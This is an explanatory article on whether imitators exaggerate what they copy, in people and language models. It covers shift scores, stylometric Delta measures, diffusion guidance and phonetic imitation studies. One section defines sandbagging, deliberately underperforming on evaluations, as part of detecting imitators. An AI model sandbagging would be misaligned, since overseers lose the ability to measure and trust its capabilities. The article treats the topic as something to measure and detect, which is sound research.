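# Do imitators exaggerate what they copy? Overshoot as evidence of imitation in people and language models

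## What does it mean for an imitator to overshoot?

An imitator overshoots by copying a feature more strongly than the original usually shows it. Suppose that Mira writes five emails in her friend Tom's style for a party game, and the guests have to tell them apart from five that he really sent. Tom's real emails, each about a hundred words long, contain 0, 1, 3, 5 and 6 exclamation marks, an average of 3. Mira's ordinary emails average 1. She noticed Tom's fondness for exclamation marks and exaggerated it in her fakes, which contain 4, 5, 5, 5 and 6, an average of 5.

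The same thing can happen wherever one party copies another. People pick up speech habits from those they talk to, forgers write in other people's names, and language models (the AI systems that generate text) can write in the style of a given author or answer as a given type of person. If imitators often overshoot, exaggeration could help identify them. But if they mostly fall short or keep their own habits, a guest who looks for exaggeration will pick the wrong emails.

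In the game, Mira is the imitator and Tom is the target. The baseline is how Mira writes when she isn't copying anyone. The number of exclamation marks per email is a marker. A marker can be any measurable feature of style or behaviour, such as average sentence length or the number of easy quiz questions someone gets wrong.

### The shift score

A simple ratio puts a number on how far Mira moved:

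$$\text{shift score} = \frac{\text{copy} - \text{baseline}}{\text{target} - \text{baseline}}$$

The formula comes from Paneru (2026), in *Please Make it Sound like Human*, who used it to judge models that rewrite machine text to resemble human writing. For Mira it gives (5 − 1) / (3 − 1) = 2. She travelled twice the distance that separated her from Tom. Other sets of fakes would have given other scores:

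| Average in Mira's fakes | Shift score | Distance from Tom's average | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | 2 | Overshoot |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | Match |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | Undershoot |
| 1 | 0 | 2 | No movement |
| 0 | −0.5 | 3 | Wrong direction |

Any score above 1 is an overshoot, meaning the copy has moved from the baseline past the target's typical value. A score between 0 and 1 is an undershoot, where the copy moves towards that value but stops short. A copy can overshoot by having less of something as well as more. If Mira's sentences average 18 words, Tom's average 12, and her imitations of Tom average 9, the score is (9 − 18) / (12 − 18) = 1.5. She has overshot because her imitations have even shorter sentences than Tom's own writing.

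Mira overshoots because her fakes typically have more exclamation marks than Tom's own writing. A single fake can't show this. Tom himself sometimes uses 5 or 6, so one fake with 5 is well within his range. It takes several fakes to establish how many Mira typically uses.

The score is unreliable when baseline and target nearly agree. If Mira averages 5.0 commas per email and Tom 5.2, the bottom of the fraction is 0.2. One extra comma in her five fakes raises their average by 0.2 and therefore moves the score by a whole point, whereas one extra exclamation mark would have moved the other score by only 0.1. If the two averages are equal, the score is undefined, because the formula divides by zero. The 0.2 may also be an accident of which emails Mira counted. The true gap may then run the other way, in which case an apparent overshoot is really a step in the wrong direction. Paneru clips scores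 to the range from −1 to 2, which limits the effect of extreme scores but also hides how large they were. Clipping doesn't help with moderate scores. One of Paneru's models scored 1.57 on question marks through an excess of about three question marks per hundred passages. A sensible precaution is to set aside markers on which the gap is small compared with the ordinary variation between texts.

Averaging across markers can also make a poor imitation look perfect. Suppose Mira scores 2 on exclamation marks and 0 on greetings, because she never noticed how Tom opens his emails. Her mean is 1, the score of a perfect copy, even though she matched him on neither marker. Paneru therefore recommends reporting the plain distance from the target alongside the shift score.

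The result also depends on the choice of baseline. If Mira's baseline comes from a few gloomy emails with no exclamation marks, her next email will probably contain one or two whether or not she is copying anybody, and this will show up in the formula as a shift towards Tom. Almost everyone also uses more exclamation marks in a party invitation than in a complaint to the landlord, so the right baseline for a fake invitation is an invitation that Mira wrote as herself.

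### How stylometry measures a writer

Much of stylometry, the statistical study of writing style, deals with features that are harder to notice than exclamation marks. Its best-known use is to work out who wrote a text. According to *Towards a better understanding of Burrows's Delta in literary authorship attribution* (Evert, Proisl and colleagues, 2015), this use assumes that individuals have idiosyncratic habits of language, which make texts by the same person resemble each other.

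Many of these habits show in function words, which are the articles, prepositions, pronouns and conjunctions that hold sentences together. They reveal little about a text's subject, and *Detecting Authorship in Political Texts with Inductive Stylometry* (2026) describes writers' choice of them as subconscious. The classic study is Frederick Mosteller and David Wallace's analysis of the Federalist Papers, essays supporting the proposed US constitution. According to *Syntactic Patterns and Stylistic Functions in Narrative Prose* (2026), it established that very common grammatical words are a stable signal of who wrote a text, largely regardless of topic.

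The standard way to turn such words into a measurement is Burrows's Delta, which John Burrows proposed in 2002. It takes the most frequent words in a collection of texts and calculates what share of each text each word makes up. It then converts each share into a z-score, which is how far the share lies above or below the collection's average for that word, measured in standard deviations (the word's usual spread). If "but" makes up 0.8% of the words in an average email among Tom's friends, with a standard deviation of 0.4 percentage points, and 1.2% of the words in Tom's, then Tom's z-score for "but" is +1. Without this conversion, a few very common words dominate the measurement, and Evert and colleagues found that words ranked below about 100th in frequency contribute almost nothing.

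Delta is the average gap between two texts' z-scores, ignoring sign. Pronin and Kazartsev (2026), in *Rank-Turbulence Delta and Interpretable Approaches to Stylometric Delta Metrics*, give a formula for it that amounts to

$$\text{Delta} = \frac{|a_1 - b_1| + |a_2 - b_2| + \dots + |a_n - b_n|}{n}$$

where *n* is the number of words in use, the *a*s are one text's z-scores for those words and the *b*s are the other's. The smaller the Delta, the more alike the two texts, and the likelier it is that one person wrote both. How well this works depends on the problem. A 2009 survey that *Syntactic Patterns and Stylistic Functions in Narrative Prose* summarises treats the case of a fixed list of candidates and plenty of text as broadly solved. It counts very short texts, changes of genre and open lists of candidates as harder. Mira's hundred-word emails are very short texts.

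Authorship attribution means picking an author from a list, while authorship verification means deciding whether a disputed text and some known texts come from the same writer. In *Catch Me If You Can?*, Wang, Tripto and colleagues (2025) trained neural networks to verify authorship for pairs of texts. The networks were right about 88 to 91% of the time on human writing. Some verification systems use a style embedding, a list of numbers that a network computes from a text. The network is trained to give texts by the same author similar numbers. Nobody has to choose the markers by hand, so the network can pick up habits that have no name.

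The drawback is that it's hard to know what a trained network is responding to, and the topic of a text can easily affect its result. Wang and colleagues gave language models a summary of a real email and asked for a new email with that content. When the models also had five samples of the author's writing to imitate, their emails passed verification as the author's work about 96% of the time. Without samples, emails from four of the models still passed about 85% of the time. The models had no example of the author's style to imitate there, so only the rise from 85% to 96% can count as imitation.

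### Why a distance cannot show overshoot

Distance alone doesn't show whether an imitator has overshot. In the table above, fakes that average 5 exclamation marks and emails that average 1 are both 2 away from Tom's average, but Mira has exaggerated him in the first case and hasn't copied him at all in the second.

Delta has this limitation too, because it drops the signs of the differences. If it used only two words, and Tom's z-scores were +1 for "but" and −0.5 for "which", a copy that doubled both habits would have +2 and −1. Its Delta from Tom would be (1 + 0.5) / 2 = 0.75. A perfectly average writer, with 0 and 0, would also be 0.75 from Tom. Distances between style embeddings likewise measure how far apart two texts are, but not whether one of them went too far.

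Speech researchers have run into a version of this. *Limitations of difference-in-difference for measuring convergence* (Sanker and Cohen Priva, 2019) examines a common measure of whether people in conversation grow more alike, which compares the absolute distance between them before and after. Mira began 2 away from Tom and ended 2 away, so this measure shows no change.

Cosine Delta, a popular variant of Delta, can't distinguish a writer's own text from a copy that exaggerates or understates every word's deviation in the same proportion. It treats each text's z-scores as an arrow and measures the angle between two arrows, so it tracks the direction of a writer's deviations from the average and ignores their size. The doubled copy, at +2 and −1, points in the same direction as Tom's text, so its Cosine Delta from Tom is zero. A weaker copy, at +0.5 and −0.25, also scores zero.

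This matters because Cosine Delta tends to beat the original. Evert, Jannidis and colleagues investigated why in *Outliers or Key Profiles?*. They had a program sort collections of 75 novels, three by each of 25 authors, into 25 groups by similarity. They then replaced every z-score with +1 (above average), 0 (near average) or −1 (below average), which removed nearly all information about size. On the German novels, the sorting remained almost as good as with the best methods. An author is identifiable mainly by which words he or she overuses and underuses, and much less by how heavily. The group's later article, *Understanding and explaining Delta measures for authorship attribution* (Evert, Proisl and colleagues, 2017), reaches the same conclusion.

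Those tests used genuine novels, not imitations, so applying their results to overshoot is an inference. But they suggest a problem for detecting overshoot, because the methods that best identify an author work partly by discarding the quantity that would reveal it. Anyone looking for overshoot has to keep the sign of each difference and examine the markers one by one.

### A strong style is not an overshoot

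Tom has another friend, Lena, who uses 8 exclamation marks in an ordinary email. Suppose she had written the fakes instead, toned herself down, and produced the same five emails as Mira, with an average of 5. Her shift score would be (5 − 8) / (3 − 8) = 0.6, so she would have undershot, even though Mira overshot with the same emails.

So a text with more of Tom's habit than Tom usually shows could come from an imitator who exaggerated, from an imitator who normally uses even more exclamation marks and held back, or from someone like Lena who wasn't imitating Tom at all. We can't tell which from the emails alone. The shift score requires the imitator's baseline, which an experimenter can measure by asking the same person or model to write without copying. With a disputed text, there is often no known imitator to measure, so an examiner can say only that the text lies beyond Tom's typical value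 on some marker. How much that should count against Tom having written it depends on the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable such a text is from an imitator than from Tom.

### Leakage and narrowing

Habits the imitator didn't change can also reveal an imitation. Mira paid attention to Tom's exclamation marks, but she may not have noticed that he writes "but" where she writes "however", or that he never uses semicolons. If she uses semicolons when imitating his emails, that is leakage, which means the imitator's own habits remain on markers it did not attend to. The shift score for a leaking marker is near 0. Function words are a natural place to look for leakage because writers give them so little thought.

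The emails from Wang and colleagues are a plausible case. About 96% of those written with samples passed the verifier as the author's, but GPTZero, a commercial detector of machine-written text, classified only 14 to 54% of them as human, depending on which of four models wrote them. The models had evidently moved towards the authors on the features the verifier was sensitive to, while keeping some features of their own that GPTZero detected. The differences between models are less reliable, because GPTZero may be better tuned to some companies' models than to others.

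Narrowing means that the copies vary less than the originals. Suppose Mira rereads Tom's emails, sees that she overdid it, and writes a second batch with 2, 3, 3, 3 and 4 exclamation marks. Her average is now 3, the same as Tom's, so the shift score is exactly 1 and this marker shows neither overshoot nor leakage. But Tom's emails range from 0 to 6, with a standard deviation of about 2.3, while hers range from 2 to 4, with a standard deviation of about 0.6. She has matched his average but not how much he varies from one email to the next. Her first batch was also too narrow, ranging from 4 to 6, so narrowing and overshoot can occur together.

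### Sandbagging, and scoring a detector

All of this applies outside writing too. Suppose the party also has a quiz, and Mira must answer ten easy geography questions as Tom would. She knows all ten answers, Tom would miss two, and she misses five. Her shift score is (5 − 0) / (2 − 0) = 2.5. On a real test, missing questions on purpose would be sandbagging, which *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) defines as "the deliberate suppression of demonstrated capability on evaluations". The term can also cover a test-taker who deliberately behaves differently from usual without scoring worse.

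Researchers often compare methods of detecting imitators by their AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". *LxCIM* (2025) explains that this is the chance that a randomly chosen positive item (here a fake email) gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one (a genuine email). A perfect detector has an AUROC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5.

Suppose the detector in Mira's game is a guest who counts exclamation marks and treats a higher count as more suspicious. Five fakes and five genuine emails make 25 pairs. In the first batch, the fake has the higher count in 16 pairs and ties in 4. With each tie worth half, the AUROC is 18/25, or 0.72. In the second batch, where Mira no longer overshoots, the AUROC is exactly 0.5, so the count is no better than chance. A guest who instead suspected the emails *closest* to Tom's average would reach 0.86 on that batch,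 because the fakes cluster there and most of the real emails don't. But that rule would also make Tom's one perfectly typical email, the one with 3 exclamation marks, the most suspicious of his five.

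## Why would a copy exaggerate the original?

Mira could have put too many exclamation marks in her fakes for several reasons. She may remember Tom using more of them than he does. She may know exactly how many he uses and add more so that the guests think of him at once. Whenever she is unsure what he would write, she may choose what he usually does. Or she may have reduced his style to the rule that Tom uses exclamation marks. These explanations predict overshoot on different markers, so the markers she exaggerates can help show why she overshot.

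### Attention to what is distinctive

Many people picture Florida's residents as elderly, although only about 17% of them are 65 or over. Bordalo, Coffman and colleagues (2016), in *Stereotypes*, trace such errors to what the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky called representativeness. A trait comes to mind easily if it is much more frequent in a group than in some comparison group, and people then overestimate how common it is. One way to write this down is

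$$\text{remembered share} \propto \text{true share} \times \left(\frac{\text{true share}}{\text{share in comparison group}}\right)^{\theta}$$

where ∝ means that the results still have to be scaled to add up to 100%. At θ = 0 memory is accurate, and higher values mean more distortion. The 2016 article lists this formula as one of several options. Bordalo, Gennaioli and Shleifer (2017), in *Diagnostic Expectations and Credit Cycles*, make it their main model, which they use to explain why investors overreact to news. They illustrate it with the hair colour of the Irish. The last column below works out the formula for θ = 0.5:

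| Hair colour | World | Irish | Ratio | Irish as remembered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 1% | 10% | 10 | 23% |
| Blond or light brown | 14% | 40% | 2.9 | 49% |
| Dark brown | 85% | 50% | 0.6 | 28% |

The share of redheads more than doubles, although red is still the least common colour. With the world as the baseline, red hair gets a shift score of 2.4 and light hair only 1.4. Overshoot should therefore be largest for habits that Tom has now and then and other people almost never have. The model applies only if the true frequencies are somewhere in memory, so it doesn't cover habits that Mira never noticed, such as Tom's preference for "but" over "however".

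This kind of memory can distort variation as well as averages. Bordalo and colleagues prove that if two groups have the same average but one varies more, people will overestimate how much the more varied group varies. If Tom differed from his friends only in being erratic, Mira's fakes should be too erratic, which is the opposite of narrowing.

Stereotypes also depend on the comparison group. The Irish seem red-haired compared with other Europeans, but Bordalo and colleagues suggest that "Catholic" is a likelier stereotype when the comparison is with the Scots. An imitator may likewise compare the target with people other than herself. Lena, who normally uses 8 exclamation marks, might compare Tom with friends who average 1 and remember his average as 4 instead of 3. If she then wrote 4, her exaggerated memory would make her undershoot, with a shift score of (4 − 8) / (3 − 8) = 0.8.

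Bordalo and colleagues tested the role of the comparison group directly. Participants looked for 15 seconds at 25 cartoon girls, 13 in purple T-shirts and 12 in green, next to 25 cartoon boys. Some participants saw boys with the same mix of colours. Others saw boys in purple and blue, which made green distinctive of the girls. The girls' shirts were identical in both versions, but the share of participants who mistook a group's less common colour for its more common one rose from 35% to 46%. Across six samples with similar designs, the effect averaged about 9 percentage points and was in the predicted direction in five.

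Survey data show exaggeration outside the laboratory. Bordalo and colleagues compared what American liberals and conservatives believed with what people thought they believed. The perceived gap between the two groups was wider than the real one in 109 of 111 comparisons, by an average of 0.62 points on scales of six or seven points. The data fit a version of the model in which people forget only the few least distinctive positions, so the distortion is moderate. It also isn't universal, since many studies of beliefs about race and gender find them roughly accurate.

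*Beliefs about Gender* (Bordalo, Coffman and colleagues, 2019) reports a later test in which people judged their own answers to quiz questions. On topics where men scored 5 percentage points higher than women, women's confidence in each answer was 2.2 to 2.5 points lower than their own ability warranted. The effect on men's confidence in their own answers was smaller and less certain.

Frydman and Frydman object to using one general formula for representativeness, because Kahneman and Tversky tailored their assumptions to each experiment. If this objection is right, a value of θ estimated from political beliefs may not apply to writing style. A larger gap is that these experiments measured what people believe and didn't ask anyone to imitate. *Stereotypes* offers good evidence that Mira could remember an exaggerated version of Tom, but it doesn't test whether she would write like that version.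 Language models may distort groups in a similar way. *Examining Alignment of Large Language Models through Representative Heuristics* (2025) found that they exaggerated political positions when a group's most distinctive answer was far from its most common one.

### Copying in order to be recognised

An imitator who remembers the target perfectly may still have a reason to exaggerate. A parallel in animal learning is known as peak shift. If a pigeon gets food for pecking at a green light and nothing for pecking at a slightly yellower one, then when it later sees a range of colours, it tends to peck most at a green further from yellow than the rewarded one. The usual explanation is that reward encourages pecking at all similar colours, while the lack of reward discourages pecking at colours near the yellower light. This discouragement reduces pecking at the rewarded green more than at a green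 slightly further from yellow.

Guests who have learned to tell Tom's emails from Mira's may react in the same way. An email with five exclamation marks could seem more like Tom's than one with three, because Mira hardly ever uses five when writing as herself. So when she wants guests to think Tom wrote an email, she may succeed more often by using more exclamation marks than he does.

Image generators exaggerate on purpose for much the same reason. A diffusion model makes a picture by starting from random noise and removing the noise in small steps. In the method of Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, the model makes two estimates at each step. One uses a label, such as "malamute" (a breed of sled dog), and the other uses no label. The method combines them as

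$$\text{guided estimate} = (1 + w) \times \text{labelled} - w \times \text{unlabelled}$$

At w = 0 this is just the labelled estimate. A higher w pushes the picture further from what the model would have drawn without a label. The estimates describe how the logarithm of probability changes from one possible picture to the next, and subtracting logarithms amounts to dividing probabilities. The method therefore aims at

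$$\text{target probability} \times \left(\frac{\text{target probability}}{\text{baseline probability}}\right)^{w}$$

which is the formula for stereotypes with w in place of θ.

To see how much overshoot this produces, take a marker that follows a bell curve (a normal distribution) with mean 0 in the baseline and mean 1 in the target, and a standard deviation of 1 in both. At a value *x*, the logarithm of the ratio is *x* − ½. Weighting the target's curve by the ratio to the power *w* gives

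$$e^{-(x-1)^2/2} \times e^{w(x - 1/2)} \propto e^{-(x-(1+w))^2/2}$$

This is again a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, but its mean is 1 + w. When w = 0.5, the copy's mean and shift score are both 1.5. Bordalo, Gennaioli and Shleifer derive the same result for investors' forecasts.

The result changes if the target is more consistent than the baseline. When the target's standard deviation is 0.5, the same w produces a mean of only 1.09, and the standard deviation falls to 0.43. Values far above 1 are so rare in the target that even a large ratio can't make them common. When the target's standard deviation is 1.2, the mean rises to 1.92. So imitators of this kind should overshoot most on habits that vary a lot from one text to the next. They should overshoot only slightly on steady habits, which should also vary somewhat less in the copy than in the original.

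*Theoretical Insights for Diffusion Guidance* (2024) supports the link with recognition. It proves that, for data from several overlapping bell curves, guidance makes a classifier more confident about which group a sample belongs to and reduces variety within the group. Pfrommer, Yuan and colleagues (2026) found similar behaviour in real image models in *Understanding Mode Collapse in Diffusion Models under Classifier-Free Guidance*. Stronger guidance moved pictures further from the average unlabelled picture in directions specific to each cluster of similar pictures, but caused no net movement in random directions. They chose those cluster directions by looking at strongly guided pictures, so some of this movement was bound to appear.

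In practice, guidance doesn't carry out the weighting exactly, as Chidambaram, Gatmiry and colleagues prove for two simple families of data in *What does guidance do?* (2024). As guidance gets stronger, it draws more samples from the edge of the target's range. If the model's estimates contain any error, strong enough guidance pushes samples outside that range. It's as if Mira moved from 5 exclamation marks to 6 in every email, and then to 15, which Tom has never used. According to *Angle Domain Guidance* (2025), the push to the edge happens only for groups on the outside of the whole collection. By analogy, someone whose comma use is average gives an imitator no obvious direction in which to exaggerate.

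Theorists disagree about whether overshoot persists when there are many features to copy. Pavasovic, Verbeek and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Classifier-Free Guidance*, simulated two groups of data points. With 2 measurements per point, guidance overshot the target's average and reduced its variation, but with 200 the overshoot almost disappeared. Their baseline is a mixture that includes the target. When many measurements point to the same group, it soon becomes clear that a half-finished sample belongs to that group, so the labelled and unlabelled estimates match and the extra push disappears. Pfrommer and colleagues model the baseline as a single crude average, arguing that real models draw poorly without a label. The two estimates then still differ, and the exaggeration continues.

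The same question applies to Mira. If she only wants the guests to recognise Tom, she can stop exaggerating once they do, and copying a few of his other habits may be enough for that. But if she keeps trying to sound less like a generic email writer, she has no natural stopping point.

For ordinary chatbots, guidance is only an analogy. *A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness* (2025) describes a version for text that compares the probability of each next word with and without the prompt. But according to *Guidance Contrastive Token Credit Assignment for Discrete Policy Optimization* (2026), developers haven't widely adopted it for running language models.

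Ahmed (2026), in *Limits of n-gram Style Control for LLMs via Logit-Space Injection*, tried a related way to strengthen a style, by steering a small language model towards the word statistics of *Don Quixote*, news headlines and scientific abstracts. Light steering improved one measure of fit to *Don Quixote* by about 25%, but stronger steering made the fit worse and eventually made the text incoherent. This failure is weak evidence about overshoot, because the formula as written makes the style's words less likely compared with all others. It adds the logarithm of a word's probability, which is never positive, and adds it only to words in the style's own tables.

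### Sharpening

Mira could also exaggerate without comparing Tom with anyone. Suppose he signs off with "Cheers" in 60% of his emails, and she ends each fake with the sign-off he would most likely use. She will write "Cheers" every time, turning a 60% habit into a 100% one. This is a sensible way to guess, because she will match Tom's own choice 60% of the time, compared with 52% if she used "Cheers" in a random 60% of the fakes.

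Sharpening means making likely choices more likely, and it can be milder than this. For example, the odds of "Cheers" are 60 to 40, or 1.5. Cubing them gives 3.375, a probability of about 77%.

Language models do the same at a low temperature. Temperature is a setting that controls how random a model's output is. The model gives each possible next token (a word or part of a word) a probability. A temperature of *T* raises those probabilities to the power 1/*T* before rescaling them, so a temperature of one third cubes the odds between any two tokens. Ho and Salimans liken guidance to low-temperature sampling because both give up variety for more typical results.

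Classifiers, which are programs that sort items into categories, can show a related effect called bias amplification. Suppose 60% of the kitchen photos in a classifier's training data show women, and the classifier must label people who are too blurred to make out in other kitchen photos. If nothing else in the photos helps, it will be right most often by always answering "woman". It will then label 100% of these people as women, which exaggerates the pattern in its training data.

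Sharpening should produce overshoot on things the target does more often than not, while rarer habits fade. If Tom adds a joke as a postscript to 20% of his emails, cubing the odds reduces that to less than 2%. If a marker follows a bell curve, sharpening narrows the curve without moving its centre. Cubing the target's curve from the earlier example would leave the mean at 1 and reduce the standard deviation from 1 to 0.58. Tom's exclamation mark counts are spread fairly evenly around 3, so sharpening alone doesn't explain Mira's average of 5 well.

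A low temperature sharpens a language model's probabilities for each token, as a matter of arithmetic. The effect on a whole text is harder to predict, because each token changes the probabilities of those that follow. Pfrommer and colleagues found a similar lopsidedness in image models. When a prompt produced a near-even split, for instance between subjects facing left and right, stronger guidance made one option more common, though the other usually survived. But this change came from guidance rather than low temperature, and it favoured the option in the model's most central picture, which was not necessarily the more common one at first. None of this evidence directly shows whether people sharpen when they imitate.

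### Turning a tendency into a rule

A description like "Tom uses exclamation marks" leaves out how often he uses them. His hundred-word emails contain about eight sentences, and perhaps three of them end in an exclamation mark. An imitator who applied the description to every sentence would use eight exclamation marks, giving a shift score of (8 − 1) / (3 − 1) = 3.5. She would also do this in every email, including complaints to the landlord, so her fakes would vary less than Tom's own emails.

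People often instruct language models by stating a tendency as a rule. *Steering at the Source* (2026), a paper on controlling a model's persona, includes a prompt with the instruction "Always try to be humorous in your responses." Even very funny people don't joke in every reply. The paper didn't use this prompt to test whether stating a tendency as a rule makes models overshoot.

*PersonaFactory* (2026) provides some indirect evidence from 200 conversations in which a model had to obey a simple constraint, such as writing at most three sentences or staying under 80 words. The model complied 86% of the time without a description of a style to adopt, and 58% of the time with one. Putting the constraint last, as an explicit override, raised compliance only to 66%. The style description evidently made the model less likely to follow instructions that should have limited the style, as one would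 expect if the model treated the description as a rule. But a reply can break a word limit without being more extreme than what the style's real users write, so these results don't measure overshoot.

An easy and direct test would be to give some imitators only the description, others the description and the rate ("about three per email"), and others the emails themselves. If adding the rate removed most of the overshoot, the lack of a rate probably caused it.

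Three of Tom's habits show how far the predictions can differ. In this table, Mira's ordinary emails resemble those of their friends:

| | Signs off with "Cheers" | Adds a joke as a postscript | Greets the reader by name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tom | 60% | 20% | 60% |
| Mira and their friends | 30% | 1% | 90% |
| Copy weighted by the ratio (power 0.5) | 74% | 55% | 38% |
| Copy with odds cubed | 77% | 2% | 77% |
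| Copy that follows a rule | 100% | 100% | 0% |

The rule for greetings is that Tom doesn't use them. Every mechanism exaggerates "Cheers", so it doesn't help explain why Mira overshot. The postscript is more useful because it becomes much more common under ratio weighting and nearly disappears under sharpening. Sharpening makes Mira undershoot on greetings, taking her from 90% to 77%, for a shift score of only 0.43, because it strengthens what Tom usually does even where other people do it more often.

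The table can't distinguish an exaggerated memory from deliberate exaggeration, because both follow the same formula. To tell them apart, someone could offer Mira a prize for estimating Tom's average correctly. If she says 5, her memory is probably at fault. If she says 3 but still writes 5, she probably exaggerated for the guests' benefit.

### Why imitators fall short

So far Mira has always been able to write the version of Tom she had in mind. In reality, her own habits may pull her back. The simplest way to describe this is as a mixture:

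$$\text{copy} = a \times \text{target} + (1 - a) \times \text{baseline}$$

If *a* is 0.6, Mira averages 0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 1 = 2.2 exclamation marks. The shift score always equals *a*, so any weight between 0 and 1 produces an undershoot. The bell-curve example gives the same result if *w* is negative. At w = −0.4, for instance, the copy's mean is 0.6. In this sense, guidance and partial imitation are positive and negative settings of the same parameter, *w*, with a perfect copy at w = 0.

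The weight *a* describes an undershoot but doesn't explain it. In a language model, one plausible cause is a strong default manner. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) links models' usual helpful-assistant persona to a particular direction in their internal activity. The default isn't fixed, because prompts and some kinds of conversation can move a model away from that persona. The finding makes it believable that a model's own habits pull on its imitations, but it doesn't measure how far those imitations fall short. Such defaults can also spread through training. In *PersonaFactory*, models trained on another model's replies, without instructions about how the assistant should write, inherited its long answers and frequent headings.

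Limited skill should make Mira undershoot most on markers that take talent or constant attention. Anyone can add an exclamation mark, but a good joke is hard to write, and she may also struggle to keep her sentences as short as Tom's while making sense. She won't change habits she hasn't noticed, which is leakage. Bordalo, Gennaioli and Shleifer point out that economic models of limited attention generally predict that people underreact to new information, whereas their own model predicts overreaction. So whether limited attention leads to exaggeration depends on whether the imitator overweights the target's striking features or simply takes in too little.

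Too few examples can make undershoot the sensible choice. Suppose Mira has read only one of Tom's emails, and it has 3 exclamation marks. He may have been in an unusually good mood, so her best estimate of his average lies somewhere between 3 and the average for people in general. How far she should trust the email depends on how much individuals differ from one another and how much each person's emails vary. Say that the friends' averages are centred on 1, with a standard deviation of 2, and that everyone's emails vary as much as Tom's. The weight on what she has seen of Tom should then be

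$$a = \frac{n}{n + 5.2/4}$$

where *n* is the number of emails, 5.2 is the variance (the squared standard deviation) of Tom's emails and 4 is the variance of the friends' averages. With one email, *a* is about 0.43. With five it is 0.79, and with twenty it is 0.94. Statisticians call this shrinkage. If the emails Mira has read average 3, these are also her shift scores, and more examples should bring her closer to Tom.

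This holds only if she has seen a fair sample and takes its size into account. If she remembers only the email with 6 exclamation marks and copies it faithfully, she will overshoot.

Exaggeration and undershoot can also cancel out. Suppose Mira remembers Tom as half as far again from her own style as he really is (θ = 0.5), but gets only 60% of the way from her usual style to the one she remembers. Her shift score is then

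$$a \times (1 + \theta) = 0.6 \times 1.5 = 0.9$$

She undershoots slightly, even though she has a caricature in mind. With this θ she would need to get more than two thirds of the way there to overshoot. How far she gets will differ from marker to marker, so in a single email she might use too many exclamation marks, which are easy to add, and too few jokes.

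## Do people exaggerate when they imitate others?

Most people who try to copy a voice or a writer fall short of the target, at least on the features researchers have compared. The clearest exaggeration comes from speakers trying to use a prestigious accent. Professional impersonators probably exaggerate too, but researchers have rarely measured how much.

### Speakers who borrow an accent

The best-known overshoot in speech comes from William Labov's *The Social Stratification of English in New York City* (1966). Many New Yorkers of the time dropped the r after a vowel, as in "floor", and pronouncing it carried prestige. Lower-middle-class speakers pronounced fewer of these r's than upper-middle-class speakers in casual conversation, but more when reading lists of words aloud, which Labov called hypercorrection. If the baseline is the lower middle class's casual speech and the target is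 the upper middle class's careful speech, the lower middle class's shift score is above 1.

That target is an assumption, because nobody asked these speakers to imitate anyone. They may instead have been following a rule that one should pronounce every r. They still dropped some, so they fell short of the rule even though they pronounced more r's than the people they supposedly admired. On this reading, hypercorrection happens when someone turns a tendency into a rule and old habits keep them from following it fully.

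Peter Trudgill found that British pop singers who copied American pronunciation left out many r's that most Americans would pronounce, but sometimes added one where American English has none, as in "saw". A simple count of r's would make their accent look more accurate than it was, because the added r's would offset the missing ones.

### Copying a single sound

Laboratory experiments on phonetic convergence, the tendency to sound more like a voice one has just heard, allow much finer measurement. Schertz (2024), in *Individual uniformity in phonetic imitation*, played 133 Americans two versions of the same words. In words like "page" and "tape", the versions differed by 100 milliseconds in the delay between the consonant's burst and the start of voicing in the vowel. In words like "sad" and "food", they differed in a resonance that depends largely on how far forward the tongue is. Schertz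 measured this resonance in Barks, a unit of frequency fitted to human hearing. The participants first repeated the words one at a time, believing they were taking a memory test. Later they heard the two versions side by side and tried to reproduce the difference.

Using two versions removes the need to know anyone's baseline. If a speaker gets a fraction *a* of the way from her usual pronunciation to whatever she hears, then

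$$\text{copy}_2 - \text{copy}_1 = a \times (\text{target}_2 - \text{target}_1)$$

and dividing the difference she produced by the difference she heard gives her shift score. If she moves further towards one version than the other, and her usual pronunciation lies between them, the result is a weighted average of her two scores.

| Sound | Difference heard | Produced when only repeating | Produced when imitating | Shift score when imitating |
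|---|---|---|---|---|
| p in "page" | 100 ms | 6 ms | 27 ms | 0.27 |
| t in "tape" | 100 ms | 10 ms | 28 ms | 0.28 |
| Vowel in "sad" | 1 Bark | 0.07 Bark | 0.40 Bark | 0.40 |
| Vowel in "food" | 1.75 Bark | 0.30 Bark | 0.96 Bark | 0.55 |

So even people who were trying to copy the difference reproduced only a quarter to a little over half of it. Zhang and Schertz got similar results in *Phonetic imitation of stops and vowels*, where they told 81 people to imitate as closely as possible. These speakers reproduced 28 milliseconds of a 60-millisecond difference in the consonants and 221 hertz of a 600-hertz difference in the vowel in "food", for shift scores of about 0.47 and 0.37. Nearly all of the shortfall on the consonants came from the artificially lengthened version, which they produced at 104 milliseconds instead of 141. They produced the natural version at 76 milliseconds instead of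 81, but it was probably close to how they spoke anyway.

People undershoot partly because these differences are hard to hear. Schertz also tested whether participants could tell which of the two versions a third recording matched. They were right 70 to 76% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Those who did better on this test also imitated more strongly when they were trying to, with correlations of about 0.6 (0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one). People can only exaggerate a feature on purpose if they have noticed it, and hardly anyone notices how many milliseconds of breath follow a p, so these experiments provide limited evidence about caricature.

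But people don't always exaggerate the features they notice. Schertz describes an experiment by Clopper and Dossey (2020) in which people repeated words after a speaker with a Southern American accent. They avoided the most stereotyped feature, the vowel that makes "ride" sound like "rahd", but moved towards the speaker on other features. They avoided the vowel somewhat less when told to imitate. Perhaps they were afraid of seeming to mock the accent, whereas a comedian wouldn't have that worry and would probably imitate that vowel first.

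### Impersonators

Professional impersonators choose features that an audience will recognise. *The Curious Case of Impersonators and Singers* (Stevenage, Singh and Dixey, 2023) reviews earlier work, including the phonetician Zetterholm's finding that different impersonators picked out the same prominent features of a given target and sometimes exaggerated them.

Stevenage and colleagues also describe a 2013 experiment by López and colleagues with five professional impersonators and three targets. The impersonators performed once from memory, which the researchers called a "caricature", and once after listening to a recording of the target, which they called a "replica". Listeners rated the replicas as more similar to the target. But the caricatures did better when listeners rated whether a voice belonged to the target, and listeners mistook two of the impersonators for two of the targets.

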